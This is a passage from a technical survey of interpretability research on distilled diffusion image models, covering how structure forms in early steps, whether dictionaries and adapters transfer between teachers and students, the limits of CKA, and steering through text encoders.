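Gandikota and Bau tracked how a picture develops by decoding $\hat x_0$, the sampler's estimate of the clean picture, at each step. They used prompts from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and measured each estimate's distance from the finished picture with DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of similarity. Distilled versions of SDXL established the picture's structure in the first step, while SDXL itself needed about 30% of its steps to reach a comparable point.

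These figures are close as shares of the whole process, because the first step of a four-step model is a quarter of its process. But a distilled model determines the structure in one pass through the network from pure noise, while SDXL needs about 15 passes in a 50-step run.

A network's activations can also contain information about a picture's structure before the predicted picture shows it. Tinaz and colleagues could read a rough layout from Stable Diffusion's activations at the first step, when the predicted picture still showed nothing. Early predictions are blurred because a model trained to minimise squared error does best on pure noise by predicting something close to the average of all pictures that fit the prompt. Adversarial training instead pushes a student model to produce one sharp picture. The 30% figure therefore describes when structure becomes visible in SDXL's prediction,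 and SDXL's activations may contain information about it earlier.

Distilled models tend to produce similar pictures from different starting noise. Gandikota and Bau tested whether the first denoising step causes this low variety. They let SDXL take the first step and a distilled model, SDXL-DMD, take the other three. They measured variety as the average DreamSim distance between pictures from the same prompt, over five prompts with 100 pictures each. A lower FID is better.

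| Model | Steps | Variety | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 50 | 0.337 | 12.74 |
| SDXL-DMD | 4 | 0.264 | 15.52 |
| SDXL for the first step, then SDXL-DMD | 4 | 0.350 | 10.79 |

Replacing one step brought back all the lost variety and more. Skipping the student's first step also improved FID, to 10.12, but the pictures matched their prompts less well. Both results support the claim that the student's first step narrows the range of layouts, and they come from interventions rather than from looking at predictions. They suggest that interpretability tests of composition in a few-step model should concentrate on the first step. An edit to composition in the second step may come too late, even if the relevant feature is still active.

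### Whether layers take over the work of steps

Zhang and colleagues found that many-step models form the layout first, then the content, and finally material and style. Surkov and colleagues cite this finding and say that composition also comes before style in SDXL Turbo, but across the layers instead of the steps. They make this remark while discussing related work and don't test it.

The idea is plausible, because a one-step model must settle composition and fit texture to it within a single pass. Distilled models fix structure in their first step, which is consistent with this idea. But that shows only that the whole pass produces structure, not which layers do.

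The word "instead" is harder to defend, because SDXL users already spoke of composition and style blocks in SDXL, a many-step model. In the 25-step edits, features from the composition block also took effect earlier than features from the style block. SDXL therefore seems to have one order across its layers and another across its steps. Distillation may simply have removed the steps and left the order across layers that SDXL Turbo inherited with its starting weights, without moving anything into the layers.

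Researchers could tell these explanations apart by removing down.2.1 and up.0.1 in SDXL during one step at a time and comparing the effects with those of the same removals in one-step SDXL Turbo. If distillation moved the order into the layers, the two blocks should differ more in SDXL Turbo than in any single step of SDXL. If SDXL Turbo inherited the order, the difference should already be present in SDXL, perhaps most clearly in the early steps. The removals would match exactly because the two models have the same blocks. Flux has no known counterpart to up.0.1, so researchers would first have to establish which blocks to compare there.

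## Whether distilled students keep their teachers' representations

If SDXL Turbo inherited the order of its blocks from SDXL, it may have inherited individual features as well. The two models have the same structure and differ only in their weights (*Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching*, 2026), so direct reuse is easy to try. In three studies, researchers moved dictionaries or adapters between teachers and students, and most of what they moved still worked. But the studies test different parts of the representation, and none includes an unrelated model for comparison.

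### What distillation leaves in place

A student normally starts as a copy of its teacher. If a layer of the teacher multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, the same layer of the trained student multiplies its input by $W + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the change made by training. Interpretations of the teacher's features should transfer best when $\Delta$ is small or affects few directions.

*SDXL-Lightning* provides a clue about the size of this change. Its developers distilled SDXL both by training the whole U-Net and by training only low-rank adapters (LoRA). An adapter of rank $r$ restricts the change to

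$$\Delta = BA,$$

where $A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns. For a layer of width 1,280 and a rank of 64 (an invented figure), $\Delta$ has no effect on inputs from a subspace with 1,216 of the 1,280 dimensions. Full training gave slightly better details, but the developers rate the LoRA versions highly too. A model can therefore learn few-step generation while much of each layer stays as it was. The developers don't offer a LoRA for one-step generation, which may need larger changes.

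*Diffusion Models Are Innate One-Step Generators* (2024) goes further, hypothesizing that most layers can stay frozen while a model learns to generate in one step. A frozen layer computes the same function as in the teacher, but its activations still change if earlier layers have changed.

The training losses do less to keep the two models alike. Consistency distillation, used for SDXL-LCM, is the strictest, because the student should turn the same noise into roughly the same picture as the teacher. Adversarial distillation, used for SDXL Turbo, trains the student to make pictures that look real and resemble what the teacher produces when it denoises a noised copy of them. Distribution matching, used for SDXL-DMD2, lets the student turn the same noise into a different picture, as long as its pictures as a group are similar to the teacher's. *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation*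 (2023), which introduced the method, also used a regression loss to match individual outputs to the teacher's. Gandikota and Bau note that DMD2 dropped this loss.

None of these losses directly requires hidden activations to match. Shuffling a network's channels and rearranging its weights to match would change the hidden directions but not the output or the loss. Training is unlikely to make such a change when the student starts with useful directions. The case for reuse therefore depends mainly on the student's starting weights.

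### SDXL Turbo's dictionaries in SDXL

Surkov and colleagues used their best one-step SDXL Turbo dictionaries, with $k = 160$, to reconstruct SDXL's block updates, and explained variance stayed high at all 20 steps. The transfer also involved a finer grid, since SDXL's larger pictures gave 1,024 vectors per block and step, compared with 256 for SDXL Turbo.

This test uses both the dictionary's encoder, which has to choose suitable features from SDXL's activations, and its decoder, which has to rebuild those activations from directions learned on the student. A high score is hard to interpret without lower and upper baselines. In a 1,280-dimensional space, even 160 random directions can reproduce an eighth of the variance of unstructured activations, and choosing the best 160 of 5,120 directions for each activation raises that share. An unrelated U-Net of the same width could provide a realistic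 lower baseline. A dictionary trained on SDXL itself could provide the upper baseline, but Surkov and colleagues didn't train one.

They also steered SDXL with these features. They added the tiger-texture feature across a pirate's entire face in one example and across a whole cat except its ears in another, during various parts of a 25-step run. These examples use the earlier dictionaries with $k = 10$, not the ones used to measure reconstruction. Their editing benchmark, RIEBench, covers only SDXL Turbo. Some SDXL Turbo features clearly work in SDXL, but nobody has measured how many.

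The same team's examples of Flux Schnell features working in Flux Dev are harder to classify because sources disagree about how the two models are related. Greenberg describes both as students of Flux Pro, whereas *NanoFLUX* (2026) describes Schnell as a step-distilled student of Dev. The features therefore moved between two students of one teacher if Greenberg is right, or from a student to its teacher if *NanoFLUX* is. Either way, the models have a common origin, which could explain why the features work in both.

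### Sliders and style adapters in four students

Gandikota and Bau moved adapters in the other direction, from SDXL to four distilled versions of it. They used three existing methods. Concept Sliders strengthen or weaken one attribute, such as age. Custom Diffusion teaches a model new concepts by changing its cross-attention layers. DreamBooth teaches a model a particular subject, which the user calls up with a special identifier in the prompt.

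All the adapters were LoRAs. With strength $\alpha$, an adapted layer computes

$$(W + \alpha BA)\,x \quad\text{in SDXL}, \qquad (W + \Delta + \alpha BA)\,x' \quad\text{in the student},$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the two models' inputs to that layer. For the adapter to have the same effect, $A$ has to find the same information in $x'$ as in $x$, and the student's later layers have to respond to $B$'s output as SDXL's do. A working adapter is therefore evidence about what the student represents and about how it uses it.

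Adapters on the cross-attention key or value matrices meet the first condition automatically. These matrices take the prompt vectors as input, and distillation changed the U-Net but not the text encoders. The inputs $x$ and $x'$ are therefore identical even if the U-Net's activations changed, so these adapters test only the second condition.

The table shows how much each adapter raised the CLIP score for its concept, as a percentage of the unedited picture's score.

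| Model using the SDXL adapter | Age | Smile | Muscular | Lego | Watercolour style | Crayon style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL itself | 20.4 | 19.7 | 34.6 | 32.2 | 34.3 | 32.7 |
| DMD2 | 17.8 | 21.4 | 26.7 | 26.8 | 31.4 | 27.8 |
| LCM | 27.1 | 19.5 | 33.8 | 26.0 | 29.6 | 24.7 |
| Turbo | 19.0 | 33.5 | 39.0 | 30.3 | 27.5 | 29.5 |
| Lightning | 24.8 | 14.0 | 33.2 | 29.7 | 39.2 | 32.5 |

Every adapter has a substantial effect in every student. The weakest transfer is the smile slider in Lightning, where its effect is 71% of what it is in SDXL, compared with 170% in Turbo. Gandikota and Bau describe the differences between students as minor, which fits the averages better than the individual cases. The six adapters' effects average 29.0 in SDXL and between 25.3 and 29.8 in the students.

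An increase above 100% isn't necessarily a better transfer. If the slider were meant to produce a slight smile, a broad grin would raise the CLIP score more but match SDXL's behaviour less closely. The percentages also depend on the score before the edit. A rise from 0.20 to 0.24 is 20%, while the same rise from 0.16 is 25%. The table has no error bars, so some of the unevenness may be noise. The CLIP scores also don't show whether a slider changed a person's identity or the background.

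The averages don't rise with the strictness of the training loss. LCM has the strictest loss of the three methods compared above but a lower average than Turbo. A student can also produce pictures that resemble SDXL's without responding to adapters as SDXL does. SDXL-Lightning's developers judge from example pictures that it preserves the original style and layout best, but it has the weakest response to the smile slider. Six adapters are too few to rank the methods, but the pattern is what we would expect if the adapters work because of the shared starting weights.

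Gandikota and Bau show example pictures but no scores for transfer from a student to SDXL. They left out LCM because they had difficulty training LoRAs on it, although LCM can use adapters trained on SDXL.

They conclude that distilled models preserve the concept representations of their base models. A control with an unrelated model would make this more convincing, but they don't report one. The ideal control would be a U-Net with SDXL's layout and text encoders, trained from different random starting weights. If the sliders failed on that model, the transfer would depend on the students being derived from the base model. If some still worked, perhaps because the shared prompt vectors were enough, the transfer to students would be weaker evidence about the U-Net. Random adapters of the same size would also help, by showing how much an adapter that has learned nothing changes the CLIP score.

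*AnimateDiff-Lightning* (2024) shows that even related models can differ too much for good transfer. Its developers distilled a module that adds motion to Stable Diffusion 1.5. When they distilled it on that model alone, it lost quality on Realistic Vision, an image model with a similar style, and lost much more on the anime model ToonYou. A module distilled on several image models at once generalised well to models it hadn't seen. Matching dimensions are therefore not enough for full transfer, and how far an adapter generalises can depend on how it was trained.

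### SANA-Sprint's features in its teacher

D-Scope, by Xu and colleagues, contains the largest quantitative test of reuse. It is also the only one of the three studies to score reuse on a diffusion transformer, since Surkov and colleagues show only example pictures for Flux. D-Scope includes a sweep of 150 dictionaries, a method for finding features and a benchmark of 1,000 edits. Xu and colleagues trained 15 dictionaries on layer 14 of SANA-Sprint and used them to steer both SANA-Sprint and its teacher, SANA. They trained another 15 on layer 14 of Nitro-1-PixArt and used them only in that model.

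#### Finding a feature from a text query

D-Scope represents each feature by a visual centroid $v_i$, so it doesn't need a caption for each one. It collects the 64 pictures with the highest activations for the feature and cuts out the patch around the strongest activation in each. SigLIP 2, a network that matches pictures with text as CLIP does, turns the patches into vectors. The centroid is the average of these vectors, weighted by activation.

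A user then enters a query such as "red dress". Direct retrieval chooses the feature whose centroid is most similar to the query's text vector $t(q)$. This can return a feature for dresses in general, because the query names both an object and a colour. Contrastive retrieval subtracts a reference query, here "dress", and uses

$$r = \frac{t(q) - t(q_{\text{base}})}{\lVert t(q) - t(q_{\text{base}})\rVert}$$

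instead. The difference should mostly represent "red".

To steer, D-Scope adds the chosen feature's unit direction $\hat u$ at every denoising step and at every position $p$ inside the object's outline:

$$h'_{t,p} = h_{t,p} + \rho\,R(t)\,\hat u .$$

Here $R(t)$ is the typical length of the activation vectors at that step, which Xu and colleagues measured on 200 unsteered pictures for each model. The strength $\rho$ is therefore relative to each model's own activations. When they applied SANA-Sprint's directions to SANA, they used SANA's scale.

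#### The benchmark and its results

The benchmark has 100 target concepts, divided equally among colour, material, texture or pattern, local appearance, and local state or geometry. Each appears in ten contexts. The prompt leaves the attribute open in five and specifies a competing one in the other five, such as a green dress when the target is red. The gain is the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between the query and a crop around the object. LPIPS measures how much the rest of the picture changes.

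Xu and colleagues compared the features with a dense reference. They generated a second picture from a target prompt describing the desired result, averaged the activations over the object's outline in both pictures, and steered with the difference. This direction uses all the channels and, unlike feature retrieval, uses the target picture's activations. They also scored a picture generated directly from the target prompt. The values in the table are in thousandths, except percentages, and the rows for retrieved features are averages over 15 dictionaries.

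| | SANA-Sprint | SANA, reused dictionaries | Nitro, own dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, direct retrieval | 21.8 | 19.8 | 17.9 |
| Gain, contrastive retrieval | 30.6 | 28.4 | 19.9 |
| Gain, dense reference | 38.8 | 34.8 | 29.0 |
| Gain, target prompt | 37.9 | 39.3 | 36.4 |
| Contrastive gain as a share of the dense reference | 79% | 82% | 69% |
| Outside change, contrastive retrieval | 160 | 239 | 52 |
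| Outside change, dense reference | 147 | 219 | 60 |

With contrastive retrieval, the features lose only 7% of their gain when applied to the teacher instead of the student. Mean-centred L1 also has the highest gain on both models, and the same three JumpReLU dictionaries have the lowest.

Xu and colleagues trained new dictionaries on Nitro, so the Nitro result is a replication by retraining. They didn't try these dictionaries on Nitro's teacher, which leaves SANA and SANA-Sprint as the only teacher-student pair in the benchmark. The features achieve a smaller share of the dense reference on Nitro than on SANA, even though the Nitro dictionaries were trained on the model they steer. So differences between model families can matter more than whether the dictionary comes from the student or the teacher.

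#### How much the gains prove

Xu and colleagues didn't train a dictionary on the SANA teacher. Such a dictionary might achieve the same gain of 28.4 or a much higher one, so we can't tell how much reusing a dictionary reduces the gain. The dense reference partly fills this gap because it comes from the teacher's own activations. It gives an upper comparison for a whole direction, but it doesn't show how well a single feature from a dictionary trained on the teacher would perform.

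The changes outside the object are about 49% larger in the teacher than in the student. The teacher takes more steps, which gives each edit more opportunities to spread. This is a more likely explanation than a poor fit between the student's directions and the teacher, because the dense reference can't suffer from that mismatch and has the same 49% increase.

Xu and colleagues also chose the strength separately for each case, trying ten and keeping the one with the highest gain, which inflates the scores. If a useless direction changed the score randomly and independently at each strength, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5, the best of ten tries would still show an average gain of 7.7. The actual inflation should be smaller because neighbouring strengths give similar pictures, but the benchmark doesn't include a random direction that would measure it.

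SigLIP 2 also retrieves the feature, selects the strength and scores the result, so an edit may score well by exploiting what this one network responds to. On SANA-Sprint, the dense reference even scores higher than images generated from the target prompt, for which no strength was selected.

These problems can't fully explain the results. Direct and contrastive retrieval have the same ten chances, but contrastive retrieval gains 8.6 more on the teacher, so it matters which feature D-Scope adds. Xu and colleagues also suppressed painting styles in the two students by changing one feature. Changing the feature selected for a style removed that style from 53.8% of SANA-Sprint's pictures and 44.0% of Nitro's, compared with 3.5% and 1.2% when they changed a feature selected for another style. They didn't repeat this control on the SANA teacher.

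Even a better-controlled steering test would cover only the dictionary's feature directions, not its encoder. D-Scope finds its features in SANA-Sprint's pictures and then adds their directions to SANA, the teacher, without running the encoder on SANA's activations. The results show that SANA responds to these directions, but not that a feature for red fabric would be active on red fabric in SANA.

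### What centred kernel alignment measures

Instead of moving features one at a time, researchers can compare whole layers. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Give both models the same $N$ inputs and put their activations in matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input and one column per channel. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

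where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) explains the intuition: two networks are similar if they agree on which inputs are similar to each other. The layers can have different widths, and rotating the activations or multiplying them all by the same number leaves the score unchanged, as *Beyond Output Matching* (2026) notes.

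As an example, take four pictures and a teacher with two channels. The first channel is 3 for bright pictures and −3 for dark ones. The second is 1 if someone wears a hat and −1 if nobody does. With one picture for each combination,

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1\\ 3 & -1\\ -3 & 1\\ -3 & -1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 36 & 0\\ 0 & 4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose that the student has kept brightness but lost hats, so its second channel is always zero. Then

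$$\text{CKA} = \frac{36^2}{36\sqrt{36^2 + 4^2}} \approx 0.994 .$$

The score is nearly perfect, although nothing in the student's layer distinguishes a picture with a hat from one without.

If the student instead keeps both properties but swaps the two channels, CKA is exactly 1. Reusing the teacher's directions still fails, because the teacher's hat direction changes brightness in the student. A high CKA score therefore doesn't guarantee that the student kept every feature, and it isn't evidence that the features it kept still point the same way.

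CKA, like the overlap score for denoising steps, doesn't measure how the rest of the network uses the activations. Two models can have identical activations, and therefore a CKA of 1, but respond differently to the same edit. If the teacher's next layer uses the hat channel and the student's does not, editing that channel adds a hat to the teacher's image and has no effect on the student's. Researchers have to intervene in both models to compare causal effects.

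Massive activations make the problem worse, because CKA depends on squared variances when the channels are uncorrelated. In the earlier example with one large channel and 999 small ones, the large channel accounted for 91% of the variance. A student that kept only this channel would have a CKA of 0.999995 with its teacher. *Latent-MOPD* (2026), a study of language models, checks for this effect by setting the 1% of channels with the largest average magnitudes to zero, separately in each model and block, and repeating the comparison. Without this step, similarity was high in some late blocks even between models from different families.

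*Representation Alignment for Generation* (2024), which introduced REPA, uses a relaxed version that compares nearest neighbours instead of all pairs of inputs. This makes the score depend less on broad differences across the dataset. But it wouldn't detect the missing hat in the example, because in both models a picture's nearest neighbour is the other picture with the same brightness.

Some evidence from image classifiers suggests that matching a teacher's outputs doesn't reliably make a student's hidden layers similar to the teacher's. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that distilled students with different starting weights resembled one another more than other pairs of networks did. But in one comparison, the students' alignment with their teacher was often below the baseline. These were small classifiers, so the result doesn't apply directly to SDXL Turbo, though it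 fits the view that a student's starting weights matter more than its loss.

### Comparing teachers and students directly

No published study seems to measure CKA between the hidden layers of a few-step image generator and those of its teacher. Existing comparisons mostly concern what the models can do. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025) used generators to match captions to pictures, choosing the caption that gave the lowest denoising error. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo did significantly worse than Stable Diffusion 3, with both at 30 steps.

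This doesn't show that distillation removed the knowledge needed for the task. Judging by its name, the student differs in generation and size from the model it was compared with, so distillation isn't the only difference between them. A few-step student may also do badly at noise levels that were rare or absent in its training, even if its features are intact.

*A Decomposable Probe for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (2026) compares teachers with students more systematically, scoring how selective each model is towards the prompt, the latent and the score function. At one setting, the prompt-selectivity score was 5.2 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.3 for its LCM student. These scores describe whole models, so they don't show which layers or features changed.

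Distillation can also reduce the variety of pictures a model makes, and how much depends on the model family. According to *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026), the teachers of SD3.5-Turbo, Qwen-Image-Lightning and Z-Image-Turbo caught up with their students on most subscores with up to 256 attempts per prompt. SDXL didn't catch up with its LCM student on any of the overall benchmarks. Sliders can still work in a model that has lost variety, since it can keep a direction for age while drawing people in fewer poses.

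Crosscoders could show which features a student shares with its teacher. Shabalin and colleagues proposed one for Flux Dev and Flux Schnell, but nobody appears to have published it. In language models, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares pairs such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The researchers trained each crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from matching tokens, rescaling the activations so that both models contributed equally. When a feature seemed to explain a difference in behaviour, they tested it by steering.

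Matching tokens is easy in Flux, because Dev and Schnell divide a picture into the same patches. Both models could receive the same noised latent, prompt and time. If feature $i$ has the decoder direction $d_i^{S}$ in Schnell and $d_i^{D}$ in Dev, the ratio

$$\frac{\lVert d_i^{S}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{S}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{D}\rVert}$$

is near 0.5 for a feature that both models use equally and near 0 or 1 for one that belongs mostly to a single model. The massive channels would need rescaling first. The choice of noise level would matter too, since Schnell tries to predict a finished picture from pure noise, while Dev can leave much of the work to later steps. Some features might then appear specific to Schnell only because Dev forms them later.

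A quicker test could use existing dictionaries. Mazur and colleagues used the same recipe to train separate transcoders for the first 16 blocks of Flux Schnell and Flux Dev, with 49,152 features in each. This tests replication by retraining. Because the dimensions match, someone could put Schnell's transcoders into Dev and compare their errors with those of Dev's own. Schnell's transcoders saw eight times as many prompts in training, so a fair comparison would need equal amounts of training data. Dev's own transcoders would give the ceiling that the SDXL and SANA studies lack, and Schnell transcoders from the wrong block could serve as a floor.

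## Steering through the text encoder

A dictionary or an adapter transfers between a teacher and its student only to the extent that distillation leaves the image network unchanged. Distillation usually doesn't change the text encoder, so researchers who find and edit features there can replace the image network without training a new dictionary, provided that the new network uses the same encoder. Some studies therefore call this kind of steering model-agnostic. How far that is true depends on what the image network does with an edited prompt and on which encoders the models share.

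### How an edited word reaches the picture

Suppose someone wants SDXL to draw a cracked teapot from the prompt "a blue teapot on a wooden table". They take the encoder's final vector for "teapot" and add a direction $\delta$ that stands for "cracked". Each cross-attention layer $m$ computes a key and a value from this vector, so the edit changes them by

$$W_K^{(m)}\delta \quad\text{and}\quad W_V^{(m)}\delta .$$

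SDXL's U-Net has 70 such layers, each with its own matrices. At an image position where "teapot" has attention weight $a$, $\delta$ adds about $a\,W_V^{(m)}\delta$, plus the effect of any change in the attention weights. The vector $\delta$ is the same in every layer and at every denoising step, and the vectors for "wooden" and "table" don't change.

In Flux, the edit enters only once, through a linear layer that maps the T5 vector from 4,096 dimensions to 3,072. The "teapot" token therefore starts with a shift of $W_{\text{in}}\delta$. Flux's blocks keep updating the text tokens, so later blocks don't receive this shift in its original form. Other text tokens can also pick up some of the edit. For example, "table" might carry a little of "cracked" into later blocks.

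Flux also uses a summary vector from its CLIP encoder, which acts through AdaLN, and editing T5 doesn't change this vector. This matters little when the edit adds something, but when the edit removes something named in the prompt, the summary vector still encodes it.

*SHIFT* (2026) steers Flux in the text stream of its double-stream blocks, between the encoder and the image tokens. It builds on CASteer, which adds directions to the outputs of cross-attention. Flux has no separate cross-attention module, so CASteer can't run on it unchanged. The text stream that *SHIFT* steers exists only in models with this block design, so the method loses the main advantage of working in the encoder, which is that it doesn't depend on the image generator's architecture.

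### Removing a concept

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, trained sparse autoencoders on text-encoder activations for Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL Turbo and Flux Dev. To steer, the user describes a concept in a few words. The text encoder turns the description into $x_C$, and the method changes the prompt's activations $x$ to

$$x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}\big(\lambda\,\text{ENC}(x_C)\big),$$

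where a negative $\lambda$ suppresses the concept. Nobody has to find or name a feature, because the edit uses every feature that the description activates. Kim and Ghadiyaram even drop the TopK limit while steering, so more features can take part than the dictionary was allowed in training. Their results are therefore weak evidence that single features have clear meanings.

All the scores come from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a detector found nudity, first for the I2P prompts and then averaged over four sets of adversarial prompts designed to get past safeguards. FID is for ordinary captions. Lower is better for every score.

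| Method | I2P | Adversarial prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 17.8 | 87.1 | 16.7 |
| Negative prompt | 0.74 | 27.0 | 18.3 |
| SDID, a direction in the U-Net's bottleneck | 3.77 | 57.1 | 22.2 |
| TraSCE, which modifies negative prompting | 0.45 | 5.8 | 17.4 |
| MACE, which retrains the weights | 1.51 | 1.7 | 16.8 |
| Text-encoder dictionary | 0.36 | 4.3 | 18.7 |

A negative prompt does nearly as well as the dictionary on I2P. The dictionary helps much more with adversarial prompts, though MACE does even better. The adversarial scores are also more trustworthy, because Kim and Ghadiyaram trained the dictionary on the I2P prompts. Those 4,703 prompts have at most 77 tokens each, so training on 400 million tokens meant more than 1,000 passes over the same text.

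The method was much less effective for violence. When it used a dictionary for the tenth of the encoder's 12 layers, 43.7% of the pictures from 750 violent prompts still counted as violent. The figure was 83.9% with a dictionary for the eighth layer.

To see what the dictionary contributes, Kim and Ghadiyaram also tried adding $\lambda x_C$ directly. If $e$ is the part of $x_C$ that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, the full method adds

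$$\lambda\,(x_C - b_{\text{pre}} - e).$$

In their example pictures, leaving out only $b_{\text{pre}}$ or only $e$ worked less well than leaving out both. They conclude that no linear approximation can replace the full method, but the formula suggests a simpler explanation. The bias $b_{\text{pre}}$ probably resembles an average text activation, so subtracting it along with the concept would damage any prompt. Only dropping $e$ requires a dictionary, and the only evidence that this helps comes from selected pictures.

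Kim and Ghadiyaram show example pictures for SDXL Turbo and Flux Dev but give no scores. The examples include changed weather, framing and colour in SDXL Turbo, and suppressed nudity in Flux. Steering through the text encoder can therefore work in a few-step U-Net and in a transformer, but the pictures don't show how reliably it works.

### Graded edits to single words

In *SAEdit*, Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) wanted to control how strongly an attribute appears and which person in the picture has it. They trained a dictionary on the final output of Flux's T5-XXL text encoder, using 12 million prompts and about 800 million tokens. The dictionary has 65,536 features, with a target of 300 active per token.

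To find a direction for laughing, the method compares prompts such as "a woman" and "a woman laughing". For each prompt, it takes every feature's highest value over all the tokens, then divides the second prompt's values by the first's. It keeps the features with the largest ratios. Repeating this for 100 pairs written by GPT-5 gives 100 sparse vectors, and a singular value decomposition extracts the direction $d$ they have most in common. The edit then changes only the chosen word's vector $e$:

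$$e' = S_{\text{dec}}\big(S_{\text{enc}}(e) + \omega d\big).$$

Because the decoder is linear, this replaces the word's vector with its reconstruction and adds $\omega$ times a vector that is the same for "woman", "kid" or any other word. After using the dictionary to choose the direction, one could store the decoded vector and do without the dictionary.

The strength also changes during denoising, starting close to zero while Flux determines the layout and then growing exponentially up to a limit. In an ablation that gave a woman an angry expression, a constant strength also altered her hair colour, necklace and dress, and the schedule prevented this. Kamenetsky and colleagues say their method leaves the denoising process untouched, but the schedule can't work in one-step generation. Kim and Ghadiyaram, who use no schedule, report that strong edits sometimes change objects that should stay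 the same, such as a bench in an SDXL Turbo picture.

Kamenetsky and colleagues tested 432 edits, each at several strengths, on 63 pictures of people. They also asked participants to compare edits made with their method, SAEdit, with those of other methods on Flux. The table shows how often participants preferred SAEdit.

| Compared with | Preserving the picture | Following the edit | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
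| FluxSpace | 59% | 92% | 93% |
| Concept Sliders, trained on Flux | 71% | 67% | 71% |
| Flux Kontext, varying guidance | 73% | 71% | 70% |
| Flux Kontext, varying the instruction | 60% | 68% | 70% |

The study collected 390 responses. If these were spread evenly over the four methods compared with SAEdit, the 59% for preserving the picture has a standard error of about five points. SAEdit's lead over FluxSpace is therefore uncertain on that measure, though not on following the edit.

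Adding a beard to a woman turned her into a man, and making a dog green turned it into a cartoon. Kamenetsky and colleagues suggest that the dictionary can't separate concepts that the image model itself associates. But they trained the dictionary on T5 alone, so the problem could be the direction or how Flux responds to it. Prompting Flux for "a woman with a beard" would help distinguish these explanations. If Flux draws one, the direction is probably at fault.

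### Naming features by what they change

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary on the penultimate layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. They kept the roughly 10% of features that were active on nouns, adjectives or adverbs. For each one, they generated four pictures with and without steering and asked a vision-language model what had changed. These names, such as "elderly" or "neon", therefore describe a feature's effect on the picture, whereas the labels for Flux's image-side features describe only when a feature is active.

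They checked the names on 100 pairs of prompts and attributes using CLIP similarity.

| Picture | Text | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | Original prompt | 0.264 |
| Steered | Original prompt | 0.216 |
| Steered | Original prompt plus attribute | 0.228 |

The steered pictures fit the prompt slightly better when the prompt includes the attribute, and Olson and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant. However, a comparison of the unsteered picture with the longer prompt is missing. If that similarity also exceeded 0.264 by 0.012, the gain would come from the extra word and not from steering. The table shows a larger change in fit to the original prompt, which fell by 18%.

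Olson and colleagues repeated the method on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and found the model "substantially harder to steer", which they attribute to its three text encoders. They trained one dictionary on the combined output of all three encoders, where some positions hold CLIP vectors and others T5 vectors, and many of the dictionary's features had no clear meaning. Training a separate dictionary for each kind of position would show whether the mixture caused the problem.

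### Which generators share an encoder

A dictionary fits one layer of one encoder, so the table sets the limits of direct reuse.

| Model | CLIP ViT-L | OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | T5-XXL | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Yes | – | – | – |
| SDXL and SDXL Turbo | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Flux Dev and Schnell | Summary vector only | – | Yes | – |
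| SANA and SANA-Sprint | – | – | – | Gemma |

SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 share both CLIP encoders, and Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux share T5. SDXL and Flux share only CLIP ViT-L, and Flux takes a single vector per prompt from it, so an edit to the word "teapot" in SDXL's CLIP vectors has no direct counterpart in Flux. SANA uses Google's language model Gemma and shares no text encoder with the others. Other diffusion transformers use vision-language models. The 2.5-billion-parameter transformer in *Guiding Token-Sparse Diffusion Models* (2026) encodes prompts with InternVL3-2B and passes the output through two additional transformer layers before cross-attention.

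A dictionary may not transfer even between models that share a text encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the last layer of CLIP ViT-L and SDXL uses the one before it, so a dictionary for the last layer would be no use in SDXL. A second encoder can also weaken an edit. Esser and colleagues designed Stable Diffusion 3 to run with or without T5, so its CLIP encoders can still supply much of the prompt's content when someone edits T5.

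Among these studies, only SAEdit, by Kamenetsky and colleagues, demonstrates direct reuse. It applies directions from one dictionary to both Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and shows example pictures for the latter. Both models are multimodal diffusion transformers, so this doesn't test a change from a U-Net to a transformer. Kim and Ghadiyaram point out that models with the same encoder could share a dictionary, but they trained a new one for each of their three models. They therefore replicated their U-Net method on Flux by retraining, without reusing a dictionary.

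DeepFloyd IF, a U-Net model released in 2023, uses T5 as its text encoder and would allow the missing test. One could apply SAEdit's directions to it and to Flux and score both on the same edits.

When a teacher and student share the same text encoder, the dictionary can always be reused. The same prompt produces exactly the same activations in both, so explained variance can't change. Successful reuse is therefore no evidence that the student's image network resembles its teacher's, and only the edit's effect on the picture can provide that evidence.

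### Features of the prompt and features of the picture

Shabalin and colleagues object that a dictionary on the text encoder affects the conditioning instead of the generation process. They think it is less likely to show the concepts that the image transformer uses. The objection is correct for anything measured on the encoder alone, because the features and reconstruction error of a T5 dictionary don't depend on Flux.

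In *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026) built directions for public figures from a dictionary on Stable Diffusion 1.4's CLIP text encoder. The phrase "CEO of Tesla" produced 63% of the signal that Elon Musk's name did, while Bill Gates's name produced little. CLIP evidently links the phrase to Musk, but the result doesn't show how the U-Net represents his face.

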